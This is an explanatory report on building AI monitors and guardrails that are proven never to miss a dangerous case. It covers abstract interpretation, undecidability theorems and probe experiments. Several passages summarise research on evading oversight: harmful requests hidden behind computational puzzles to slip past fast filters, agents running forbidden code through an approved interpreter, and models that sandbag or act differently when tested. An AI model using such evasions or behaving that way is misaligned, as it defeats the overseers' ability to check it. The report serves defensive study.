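# Safety checks on neural network computations that never miss a dangerous case

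## What it means for a check never to miss

A safety check on a computation is a program that either accepts a case or raises an alarm. It can err by stopping something harmless or by letting something dangerous through. Some engineers, including those who write flight software, use checks that can raise false alarms but are proven never to miss an error of a stated kind. The question here is whether anyone can build such a check for a neural network, the kind of program behind present-day artificial intelligence. The checks considered are monitors, which read a model's internal values or its actions while it runs and either accept or flag the run. Developers usually train a monitor on examples and then count how often it misses on a test set, which is a much weaker standard than a proof that it never misses.

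A neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins with a very small network that has one input x and the output max(0, 2x + 1). For x = 3, the output is 7. For x = −2, the sum is −3, so the output is 0. Real networks have many layers, and some use other operations, but every intermediate result is still a number that a monitor can read.

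Suppose the tiny network takes inputs from 0 to 10 and an output above 10 is dangerous, which happens whenever x is above 4.5. A monitor that raises an alarm when the activation exceeds 8 catches every dangerous input, but it also stops the safe inputs between 3.5 and 4.5. With a threshold of 12, it misses the dangerous inputs between 4.5 and 5.5. A threshold of 10 would be right for every input, but real cases seldom allow such an exact threshold. A monitor often reads activations partway through the computation, and it then has to allow for everything the remaining layers could do with them.

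### The four outcomes

| | The case is dangerous | The case is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The check raises an alarm** | correct alarm | false alarm (false positive) |
| **The check accepts** | miss (false negative) | correct acceptance |

"Positive" means "alarm" in this table, as it does in a University of Washington lecture on program analysis. The bad outcome is therefore a false negative, where the check raises no alarm in a dangerous case.

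Filling in the table requires a specification, the exact statement of which cases count as dangerous. In an example Albarghouthi mentions, a network that steers aircraft away from collisions should turn the aircraft right if an intruder approaches from the left. The table also requires a domain of the guarantee, the set of inputs and conditions for which the guarantee is claimed. In the toy example, the domain was the inputs from 0 to 10.

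Write D for the domain, S for the safe cases in D, and A for the cases in D that the check accepts. The misses are the members of A that lie outside S, and the false alarms are the members of S that lie outside A. A check is sound when it has no misses:

A ⊆ S.

A check is sound if every input it accepts is safe. It is exact if it also accepts every safe input (A = S), so it raises no false alarms. The monitor with its threshold at 8 is sound but not exact, because it accepts inputs only up to 3.5, while inputs up to 4.5 are safe.

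Under this definition, a check that raises an alarm on every case is sound for any specification, because its accepted set is empty and the empty set lies inside every set. A University of Maryland lecture describes this as "Trivially Sound: Say everything". Such a check is worthless because it stops all the work it was meant to protect. The opposite check, which accepts every case, raises no false alarms but misses every danger.

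A check that rejects every case is sound, so a proof of soundness is of little use until we know how much the check still accepts. This second quality is usually called precision, and the more precise of two sound checks raises fewer false alarms on the same cases. Nearly all the work in the field goes into improving precision.

### How program analysers obtain the guarantee

Designers of static analysers, tools that examine a program's text without running it, faced this problem long before anyone wanted to monitor a neural network. Testing cannot guarantee that no error is missed, since even extensive testing leaves most possible runs untried. A perfect tool is also impossible, because no algorithm can decide every question about every program. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2008) lists the ways an automatic tool may fall short: it may run forever on some programs, miss errors, or raise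 false alarms. A sound tool, meaning one that never misses an error, must therefore raise some false alarms if it always finishes.

In 1977, Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot set out abstract interpretation, the standard way of building such a tool. The analyser computes an over-approximation R′ of the exact set R of states a program can reach. R′ contains every state in R and perhaps some unreachable ones, so R ⊆ R′. If R′ contains no error state, neither does R, and the program is free of that error. If R′ does contain an error state, the analyser reports it. The error may be real, but if no run can reach that state, the report is a false alarm.

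To make R′ computable, the analyser describes sets of values with a family of simple shapes, called an abstract domain. The simplest useful family is the intervals, which keep a lowest and a highest value for each variable. Take a three-line program whose input x is a whole number from 0 to 10, with division by zero as the error to exclude:

```
y = x + 2
a = 100 / y
b = 100 / (y - x)
```

After line 1, the analyser has y in [2, 12]. This interval does not contain zero, so the analyser has proved, without trying any inputs, that the division on line 2 is safe for all of them. On line 3, it computes the range of y − x from the intervals [2, 12] for y and [0, 10] for x. The smallest y minus the largest x is −8, and the largest y minus the smallest x is 12, so the range is [−8, 12]. This range contains zero, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero. No run can divide by zero there,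 because y − x is always exactly 2. The analyser misses this because separate intervals for x and y do not record how the two are related.

A richer abstract domain removes the alarm. Octagons, another of the families on Cousot's page, hold constraints on pairs of variables of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. With octagons, the analyser can keep both y − x ≤ 2 and x − y ≤ −2 after line 1, which together mean that y − x = 2 and show that line 3 is safe. Both analyses are sound, but the one with octagons is more precise and needs more computation, since there are many more pairs of variables than variables.

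If line 2 had been a = 100 / x, the alarm there would have been genuine, because x can be 0. Until someone resolves a genuine alarm, it can hide others. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, describe two successive lines that both divide by X, with X in [0, 10]. The analyser warns only about the first line. It treats a run as over once an error occurs, so by the second line it takes X to lie in [1, 10]. A lack of alarms in the rest of a program is therefore reliable only after someone has dealt with every alarm the analyser did raise.

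### Astrée and the Airbus flight software

Souyris and Delmas, who are Airbus engineers, were assessing Astrée, the best-known success of the method. A group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began work on the tool in November 2001. It analyses C programs for run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and reading beyond the end of an array. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 the tool proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors. The analysis of the program's 132,000 lines took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a 2.8 GHz PC with 300 megabytes of memory, and it produced no false alarms. Airbus was using Astrée on the control software of the A380 by the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft first flew.

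Zero false alarms is a remarkable result. According to the same page, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of the basic operations in a C program. Even a rate of 1% would leave 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. Someone would have to check them all by hand, and people make mistakes doing that too.

Astrée's designers reached zero false alarms by giving up generality. They built it for one family of programs, those that read sensors, compute and write outputs at every clock tick, and they added abstract domains for what those programs contain, including digital filters. Intervals and octagons gave very loose ranges for a filter's output, so cascades of filters produced many false overflow alarms. Adding a domain made for filters eliminated those alarms.

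Souyris and Delmas describe the work left to the user. Their program had about 200,000 lines and more than 10,000 global variables, and each analysis took about six hours. The first run gave 467 alarms. *Astrée*, a companion paper by Delmas and Souyris, traces many of these to one small piece of code that the program uses repeatedly. A value entered this code with a range of roughly −5,000 to 6,700 and came out with a range of about −1 million to 1.4 million. After a second pass through the same code, the range was the largest that the number format can hold. The cause was widening, in which the analyser deliberately enlarges a range so that its analysis of a loop ends. The analyser's developers supplied an option to widen half as often, and 327 alarms remained.

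Many of those false alarms came from a function in the aircraft's software that interpolates in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the table the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, so the divisor is never zero. But the analyser computed the difference from a separate range for each entry, so it could not rule out zero. The three-line program raised a false alarm for the same reason. The engineers inserted a hint that made Astrée analyse the function separately for each position in the table, and the number of alarms fell to 11.

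Some of the 11 alarms were justified. One concerned a division by the sum of two hardware registers. The program tests the registers, then reads them again for the division, and their contents may change in between. No false alarms remained by the end of the exercise, and the authors stress that the person doing the work was not an expert in the method.

None of this tuning put soundness at risk, because a hint affects only how finely the tool divides up its work. False information about the outside world could, however. The engineers told Astrée the range of every sensor input, that sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1, and that the main loop runs at most 3,600,000 times (ten hours, at the ten-millisecond tick they give as an example). They also rewrote some assembly-language functions in C, or removed them. The proof holds if these statements are true of the aircraft and the rewritten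 parts behave like the originals. It covers only run-time errors, such as division by zero. Souyris and Delmas note that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. For example, it could still steer the aircraft into a hillside.

*From Soundiness to Soundness* (Smaragdakis, 2016) raises the broader objection that no practical static analysis framework is really sound, because the proofs cover a restricted version of the programming language and real programs use the rest of it, for instance by loading new code while they run. This seems right for tools that analyze everyday software. Flight software is about the best case for avoiding this problem, since Astrée accepts only programs without recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and the Airbus programs use neither. The objection explains why a claim of soundness is worth little unless it states what it covers. Neural network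 arithmetic is far more regular than most software, but the danger is usually much harder to specify than a division by zero.

### Two opposite uses of "sound"

The word "sound" can mean something different in the literature on monitors than it does in this literature. Smaragdakis gives a definition that covers both meanings, calling an analysis sound if all its claims are true. A verifier's claim is that a program has no errors beyond those it reports, so a sound verifier finds every error. A bug detector's claim is that the errors it reports are real, so a sound bug detector raises no false alarms but may miss any number of errors. Tools that watch a program while it runs have mostly been bug detectors.

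In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), a monitor follows a run as it unfolds and may accept it, reject it or give no verdict. The monitor is sound if it accepts only runs that have the desired property and rejects only runs that lack it. Violation-completeness is the separate requirement that it reject every run that lacks the property. A monitor that never gives a verdict is therefore trivially sound, just as a check that stops everything trivially never misses a dangerous case. But if the system continues when there is no verdict, this monitor misses every dangerous run. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) also treats soundness and completeness as separate requirements.

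Work on neural networks tends to use "sound" as it is used in verification. In the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a verifier is sound if it never accepts a network in which the undesired event can happen. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, apply the same meaning to a monitor that watches a physical system, such as a spacecraft approaching another, together with a neural network that serves as a certificate. As long as the network meets certain conditions, the system stays out of its unsafe states. They call the monitor sound if a positive verdict guarantees that the conditions hold up to a fixed time ahead. The monitor uses the construction from program analysis at run time. At each step it computes a region that contains every state the system could reach in the near future and verifies the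 conditions throughout that region. A failure anywhere in the region triggers a warning, even if the system would never have gone there.

From here on, this report uses "sound" only as verifiers do, to mean that whatever a check accepts is safe, relative to a stated specification and domain. A sound check may still raise false alarms. A case counts as accepted if the check raises no alarm, even if it outputs nothing. A monitoring paper that proves its monitor sound in the other sense shows that the alarms are justified. A separate result, on violation-completeness, would show whether the monitor misses violations.

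## Stating the danger so that a check can decide it

A guarantee that a check never misses a dangerous case covers only the dangers described in its specification. Astrée's proof, for example, covered run-time errors but not bad steering. With neural networks, a specification can leave out much more of what people fear. One developer may want an output number to stay below a limit, another may want an agent (a model that acts through software tools) never to make a certain payment, and a third may want a chatbot never to do anything harmful. A check can guarantee far more for the first two developers than for the third.

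### Limits, actions and meanings

A danger is easiest to state as a limit on the network's output values. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) defines a dangerous output by a set of linear inequalities that must all hold. For a network that outputs a steering angle and a speed, the condition might be an angle above 20 degrees and a speed above 80 kilometres per hour. The network is safe if no input in the domain produces such an output. A computer can check the inequalities directly, without human interpretation. The domain may be harder to state than the danger, because no simple formula over pixels identifies photographs of a road bending to the right. The method trains a second network on labelled examples to recognise such properties, so that part of the specification is only as reliable as the training.

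Rules about actions can be almost as clear. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the running example of an assistant that sends emails and makes payments for its user. One rule caps the total the assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day. A check can enforce this by keeping a running total for each recipient and comparing it with the cap before every transfer. Another rule forbids the assistant to send anything after the user has revoked its access, which a check can enforce by remembering one bit. A third forbids it to email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. A check can easily look up the recipient, but whether a message contains personal data is a judgment about meaning that only a fallible judge can make. Ray's guarantees are relative to the judge's answers, so they still hold if the judge overlooks a telephone number written out in words and the email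 is sent.

A specification such as "harmful" depends entirely on judgment. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) writes the label as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text of a request, I is the person's intent and C is the context, including whether the person has authorization. Someone analysing a malicious program during an authorized investigation may use the same vocabulary as someone who wants to deploy it.

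Schwarz tested what happens when training examples are used in place of a specification. For each of five language models, he trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests. He set the alarm threshold so that about 95% of another 100 harmful requests scored above it. On new requests of the same broad kinds, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. He then applied the same probes and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests, each containing a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic. The probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones, including 69 of 70 for one version of Llama 3.1.

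The harmful request scored higher than the other request in roughly 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores overlapped so much across pairs that no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using matched pairs, the average of the two error rates stayed between 23% and 33%. On XSTest, a standard set of harmless prompts, the original thresholds rarely blocked anything, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

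The broad training examples had in effect defined danger as "concerns a dangerous subject". Probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs instead recovered the distinction in all three models he tried, so the activations did contain the information. The pairs are synthetic, and their labels rest on manual review of what each request asks for, so even a probe that matched the labels perfectly would not identify who was asking.

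### When safe and dangerous inputs give the same activations

Some false alarms result from limits on what a monitor can read. Suppose the unit from the tiny network above, which computes max(0, 2x + 1), also accepts negative inputs. It outputs 0 for both x = −1 and x = −3. Suppose also that −3 is dangerous and −1 is safe, for a reason unrelated to the output. A monitor that reads only this activation must give both inputs the same verdict. To be sound, it has to raise an alarm at −3, so it also raises a false alarm at −1.

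In general, let h(x) stand for all the values that the monitor reads when the input is x. With D for the domain and S for the safe cases in it, every sound monitor raises a false alarm on each member of

{x ∈ S : h(x) = h(x′) for some x′ in D that is not in S}.

More training or computing power cannot shrink this set. The most precise sound monitor raises an alarm exactly when it reads values that some dangerous case could produce. It avoids false alarms only if no safe case produces the same values.

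The argument does not apply when the specification is a limit on the network's output and the monitor reads everything that the later layers use. Two inputs that give the monitor the same values then produce the same output, so they are either both safe or both dangerous. False alarms become unavoidable when the danger depends on something in the input, or in the world, that cannot be determined from the values the monitor reads.

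Image classifiers can lose a lot of information this way. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied inputs that people would label differently but to which a network responds identically. Two causes are the ReLU and subsampling, which discards some of the values. To construct examples, they built a classifier in which every step can be reversed. Its last layer holds 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that do not affect the classification. They combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as the first.

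This network's error rate on ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a well-known classifier. The team also produced approximate matches on an ordinary network by searching for images with nearly the same scores. In a simpler test, a network learned to tell points on a small sphere from points on a large one with 100% accuracy, yet a point could still be moved from one sphere to the other without changing the network's answer. A monitor that reads only the class scores therefore cannot be exact for a danger that depends on what the picture shows, unless its domain excludes constructed images like these. Reading the unused numbers as well would distinguish the images, because the reversible network as a whole loses no information.

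Language models seem to keep their input much better. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard text-generating transformer, different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last word-piece of the prompt. The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different activations, so the second case holds. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore fall outside that set with probability one, and training by gradient descent does not move them into it. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same activations. The paper also gives an algorithm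 that recovers the exact prompt from a layer's activations.

The theorem implies that a monitor that reads the complete final state of a language model faces no unavoidable false alarms of this kind, as long as the danger depends only on the prompt. It does not cover quantization (rounding the numbers to save memory), non-smooth functions such as the ReLU, or weights set by hand. Many monitors read much less than the complete final state. Schwarz's probes, for example, reduce thousands of activations to a single score, and very different requests can share a score. The danger can also depend on authorization, which is not in the prompt. If an investigator and a criminal type the same words, every activation is the same for both, so a sound monitor that reads only the activations has to stop the investigator too.

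Distinct activations guarantee that some function separates the safe prompts from the dangerous ones, but they don't provide a way to build the monitor. The function may be extremely hard to compute, or there may be no algorithm that computes it.

### Rules that no algorithm can decide

A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single algorithm always finishes with the correct answer. The classic undecidable question is whether a given program will ever stop running. If it does, running it will eventually show that, but no amount of waiting can show that it will run forever.

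Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. To see why, suppose an algorithm could decide whether a program ever deletes the user's files. For any program e, we can write a new program that first runs e without any visible effect and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files exactly when e stops, so the algorithm would also decide whether e stops, which is impossible. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which is easy to decide.

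*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the theorem to a check that sits between a language model and the computer on which the model runs programs. No such check can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one without also blocking programs that don't. A finite blacklist will always miss some of the dangerous programs, because infinitely many programs behave the same way.

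*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a result for any set B of forbidden strings, whether or not the strings are programs. A guard here is a check that reads the prompt and the finished output, then blocks or passes the output. An exact guard blocks every output in B and passes all others. If the model can emit every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable.

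If an algorithm decides B, a guard can run it on each output and block exactly the members of B. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string w is forbidden. They can try prompts and random seeds one after another until the model produces w, which must happen eventually because the model can emit every string. They then give the guard that prompt and w. The guard blocks w exactly when w is in B, so this procedure decides B.

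If B is undecidable, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. If a sound guard blocked only finitely many, an engineer could use the same search to pair each string with a prompt, and add the wrongly blocked strings to the procedure as a list of exceptions. The amended procedure would decide B, which is impossible. For the same reason, a guard that never raises a false alarm passes infinitely many forbidden outputs. Random choices do not help, because for any guard that uses them, there is some output on which it is wrong with probability at least one half.

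A list of banned phrases is decidable, so an exact guard for it exists. A rule that forbids all false sentences of arithmetic and no true ones is undecidable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. So is a rule that forbids programs that would perform a harmful action when run, by Rice's theorem. Amer and colleagues also prove undecidability for messages that lead the recipient to do harm, but only for an idealized recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They note that this is not a theorem about persuading people. The ordinary word "harmful" does not define a set of strings, so we can't ask whether it is decidable until someone specifies one.

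### What watching a program can confirm

Some undecidable rules are worse than others. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and uses a rulebook to decide which may run. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can verify in finite time.

If a program breaks the rule "never open the safe", the number of steps it took is a certificate of the violation, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and watch it open the safe. Safe programs do not all have a matching certificate. For example, a program might run another program e invisibly and open the safe if e stops. It is safe exactly when e runs forever, and no system of certificates can establish this for every e that does. Pérez-Acle gives a concrete case, a program that searches the even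 numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. This program does not open the safe in a test run of a million steps, but it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a certificate of its safety would prove the conjecture.

For confidentiality, even a violation can be impossible to confirm. A program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. Suppose a program publishes a 0 at once when the secret is 0, but when the secret is 1, it first runs the program e and publishes a 0 only if e stops. If e never stops, the program leaks the secret, because it publishes a 0 in one case and nothing in the other. But an observer still waiting for the second output cannot tell whether it is late or will never come. Compliance cannot be confirmed either, because a program that has leaked nothing so far may publish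 the secret later.

Watching a program for a limited time also cannot show whether it obeys a rule that every request must eventually receive an answer, because the program may still answer a pending request or fail to answer a later one.

| Rule | Can finite evidence confirm every violation? | Can finite evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
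| Never let the output depend on the secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

A longer rulebook does not solve the problem, because for any rulebook that certifies only safe programs, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it leaves out. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook can never certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. The program is as long as the rulebook's verifier plus a roughly constant amount of extra code, which was 938 to 949 characters for four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters.

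### Dangers that take two runs to see

Confidentiality has a further difficulty, even when every run is short. Suppose a company's assistant serves many customers, and one of them asks which delivery address is on file. The assistant replies with an address. If it has leaked another customer's data, the reply would have changed if that customer's data had been different. A single transcript contains only one of the two replies, so it cannot show whether the reply depended on the other customer's data.

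*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) lists several dangers of this type, including a model that behaves differently when it detects a test and a model that deliberately performs below its ability. In formal verification, these are called 2-safety hyperproperties, which means that showing a violation takes a pair of runs. Any single transcript could have come from a system that leaks or from one that does not, so the argument from identical activations applies to transcripts too. If the guarantee covers all such systems, a sound monitor that reads one transcript at a time must raise an alarm on every transcript.

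When the systems are known, one transcript may carry some statistical information. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from leaking runs. The total variation distance TV(P₀, P₁) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Xu measures a monitor by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean runs it approves, and uses a classical bound:

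balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

Let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. The monitor's balanced accuracy is ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. The difference P₀(A) − P₁(A) cannot exceed the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁, so the bound holds for every monitor that reads one transcript, however capable it is.

The bound is more restrictive for a monitor that never misses. It approves no leaks, so P₁(A) = 0, and the bound gives P₀(A) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁). The monitor must therefore raise false alarms on at least a fraction 1 − TV of the clean runs, and often on many more. In Xu's experiments, a leaked value is sometimes of an obviously wrong type, such as a blood group where an address belongs, and otherwise as plausible as the customer's own. If 90% of leaks are of the obvious type, the total variation distance is 0.9, and the best monitor reaches a balanced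 accuracy of 95%. But the other 10% of leaks show a plausible address. To catch those too, a monitor has to flag every plausible address, so it flags every clean run.

Real monitors may fall well short of even the statistical limit. Xu tested nine language models as monitors. When every leak was of the obvious type, a 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged about 61%. In a similar comparison, telling the models to verify that the value was of the right kind for the field raised their average from 59% to 84%.

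A second run helps more than a better monitor when the leaked value is plausible. Xu replayed the same request with different data for the other customers and gave the models an explicit rule for comparing the replies. They reached 90%, but stayed at chance when he told them to imagine the second run instead.

A language model may word its reply differently each time, which complicates the comparison. If both kinds of system can produce the same replies with different probabilities, no finite number of runs proves a leak with certainty, and detecting a difference of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² runs. The results also depend on which parts of the replies the monitor compares. Comparing only the requested field caught 99.7% of the leaks in that field but only 1.4% of those elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but raised false alarms on 75.7%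 of clean runs.

### How far the impossibility results reach

The theorems about undecidable rules concern the number of false alarms, not their frequency, so a guard can have infinitely many possible false alarms and still a very low false alarm rate. Amer and colleagues make this point against their own result. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings covers, say, 99.9% of it. A guard that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it raises a false alarm on at most 0.1% of outputs. Such a guard exists for every rule, decidable or not, but finding it is difficult because no general procedure can sort the finite set correctly when the rule is undecidable.

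Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30% of those with 24. Running each for 128 steps caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. Random programs seldom delay a violation for long, so the low error rates are reassuring about accidental violations. They are little evidence about deliberate ones, because someone who knows the length of the test can write a program whose violation comes after the test ends.

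A gatekeeper also does not need to classify every program. Pérez-Acle shows that it can meet all its obligations if some checkable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must reject. The verifier for eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the core of an operating system, works this way and admits only programs it can prove safe. The same freedom made it possible to specialize Astrée for one family of flight programs. The theorems rule out a sound and exact check for all programs, but an engineer may need only a sound check that accepts the programs actually in use.

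Another reply is that real systems are finite. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, the set of forbidden outputs is finite and therefore decidable, so an exact guard exists, in principle as a table of every forbidden output. Amer and colleagues add that, for an undecidable rule, no algorithm can produce the right table for every maximum length, so knowing that the table exists may not help much in practice.

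Limits on an agent's resources have a similar effect. Franco and Gershenson show that safety becomes decidable when an agent's context, the values it handles and the running time of its tools are all bounded, provided that the class of dangerous programs is also decidable. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, and probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Bounding the agent alone is not enough, because recognizing a program by its behaviour remains undecidable. An alternative is to count a program as dangerous if it matches a known dangerous program within a fixed number of steps. But this misses a copy that idles for that many steps before doing the same thing. Such a copy may do no harm on a computer that stops it in time, but it could still do harm on another.

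Limiting the rule to a program's first T steps does not make checking fast, either. Running the program for T steps shows whether it breaks the rule, and Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so a checker that answers early is wrong about that program.

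Neural networks are easier to check than programs in general. A network without loops performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always finishes. If the danger is an output that exceeds some limit, a monitor can wait for the output and check it exactly. Proving in advance that every input in a domain keeps the output within the limit is harder. This is decidable for a fixed ReLU network with a bounded domain and linear limits on the output, although the general problem is NP-complete. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out guarantees about the numbers in such a network.

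### Exact monitors for actions

For agents, the most useful way to avoid undecidability is to judge each action as it comes up instead of judging the program in advance. Amer and colleagues consider a monitor that sees each action just before it happens and can stop the program. They write Bad for the set of forbidden sequences of actions, where every continuation of a sequence in Bad is also in Bad. An exact monitor exists if and only if Bad is decidable. When the rule is a list of forbidden actions, the monitor only has to compare each attempted action with the list, even though no algorithm can decide from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever perform a listed action.

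Ray reaches nearly the same boundary for gates that approve an agent's tool calls. A gate can enforce a rule if and only if every violation shows up after finitely many actions and the gate can recognize it at that point. Spending caps and revoked access meet this condition, but a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation does not. The gate cannot take back a payment it has allowed, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a run in which the confirmation would have come.

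These exact monitors must be able to see every action, stop each one, and recognize forbidden actions as they occur. If the rule forbids sending a harmful message, the monitor can detect the attempt to send but still has to determine whether the message is harmful, so the earlier difficulty remains. A list of approved tools can have the same problem. Franco and Gershenson point out that if the list includes an interpreter that runs any code, an agent restricted to those tools can still run a forbidden program by passing it to the interpreter as data.

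### When an exact filter exists but is too slow

If a rule is decidable, some algorithm can apply it, but that algorithm may be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that read prompts before a language model does. A useful filter should need much less computation than the model. They prove, under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, that for some models no such filter works. An attacker can hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt behind a puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve. The model can do enough computation to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter cannot tell that the prompt contains a harmful request.

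Since the filter cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt, it must block both at almost the same rate. To catch nearly all the hidden requests, it would have to block nearly all innocent prompts too. A slower filter could solve the puzzle and classify the prompt correctly, so the obstacle is limited computing time rather than undecidability.

Ball and colleagues prove a related result for filters that read outputs, which holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. In this result, whether an output is harmful depends on a standard that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Ball and colleagues note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to determine, so the result does not apply to numerical limits or lists of banned phrases. They also acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way. The theorems show that no method of building fast external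 filters can succeed for every model, but they do not establish how well filters work on the models people actually train.

The result about prompts assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's weights and architecture while it runs. In the construction, the model must recover the hidden request before following it, so its intermediate values must contain the request in some form. A monitor that reads activations has an advantage over the filter because it can read those values without repeating the work that produced them. To guarantee that it misses no dangerous case, the monitor must also determine which outputs the rest of the network could compute from those values.

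## Bounding what a network can compute

Abstract interpretation, the method behind Astrée, can also bound the outputs that a network computes from a given set of values. The set may be the inputs in the domain, or the values still possible after a monitor has read some activations. The analyser starts with a simple shape that contains the whole set, then works forward through the layers, applying a rule for each operation. The rule takes a shape containing every value that can enter the operation and produces one containing every value that can leave it.

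Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that networks, unlike most programs, have many nonlinear steps but typically no loops. Without loops, the analyser doesn't need widening, which caused many of Astrée's false alarms. Its main difficulty is the ReLU, and octagons and other classical domains are poorly suited to a program with thousands of ReLUs.

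A network with two units is enough to compare the main methods. Its input x ranges over [−1, 1]:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

One unit outputs the size of x and the other outputs zero, so y is the absolute value of x, and its true range is [0, 1]. Suppose y is dangerous above 1.5. No input makes y that large, so any alarm is false.

### Intervals

Intervals are the method that needs the least computation. For a weighted sum z = w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ + b, where each vᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], z is lowest when vᵢ is lᵢ wherever the weight is positive and uᵢ wherever it is negative. The opposite choice gives the highest value. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

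In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. This interval includes values above 1.5, so the analyser raises a false alarm.

The sum reaches 2 only if h₁ and h₂ are both 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The intervals do not record that both units depend on the same x. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, trace this loss of precision to the step that copies a value. Copying x produces the pair (x, x). These pairs form the diagonal of a square, but the interval rule returns the whole square. The same problem caused the false alarm about y − x in the earlier three-line program.

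Rewriting the network does not fully solve the problem. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that no ReLU network computing |x| has interval bounds on its output that are exact for every range of inputs. It also cites a result that, for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any error ε above zero, some network approximates the function and has interval bounds accurate to within ε.

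Small errors still matter when two classes lie close together. Mirman and colleagues place points on a line, two units apart, with labels that alternate between two classes. A network should give every input within a distance α of a point the same label as that point. A network with one hidden layer can always do this for α below 1, but interval analysis cannot prove it once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), which is nine points for α = ½. Interval analysis can prove more about networks with more layers, but it still fails with just three points if the guarantee has to extend all the way to the boundaries between the classes.

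### Zonotopes

A zonotope records which values depend on the same inputs. The analyser writes each value as a constant plus multiples of symbols e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. Two values that depend on the same input contain the same symbol, so the analyser can cancel the shared part when it adds them. This lets it compute weighted sums without introducing any approximation error.

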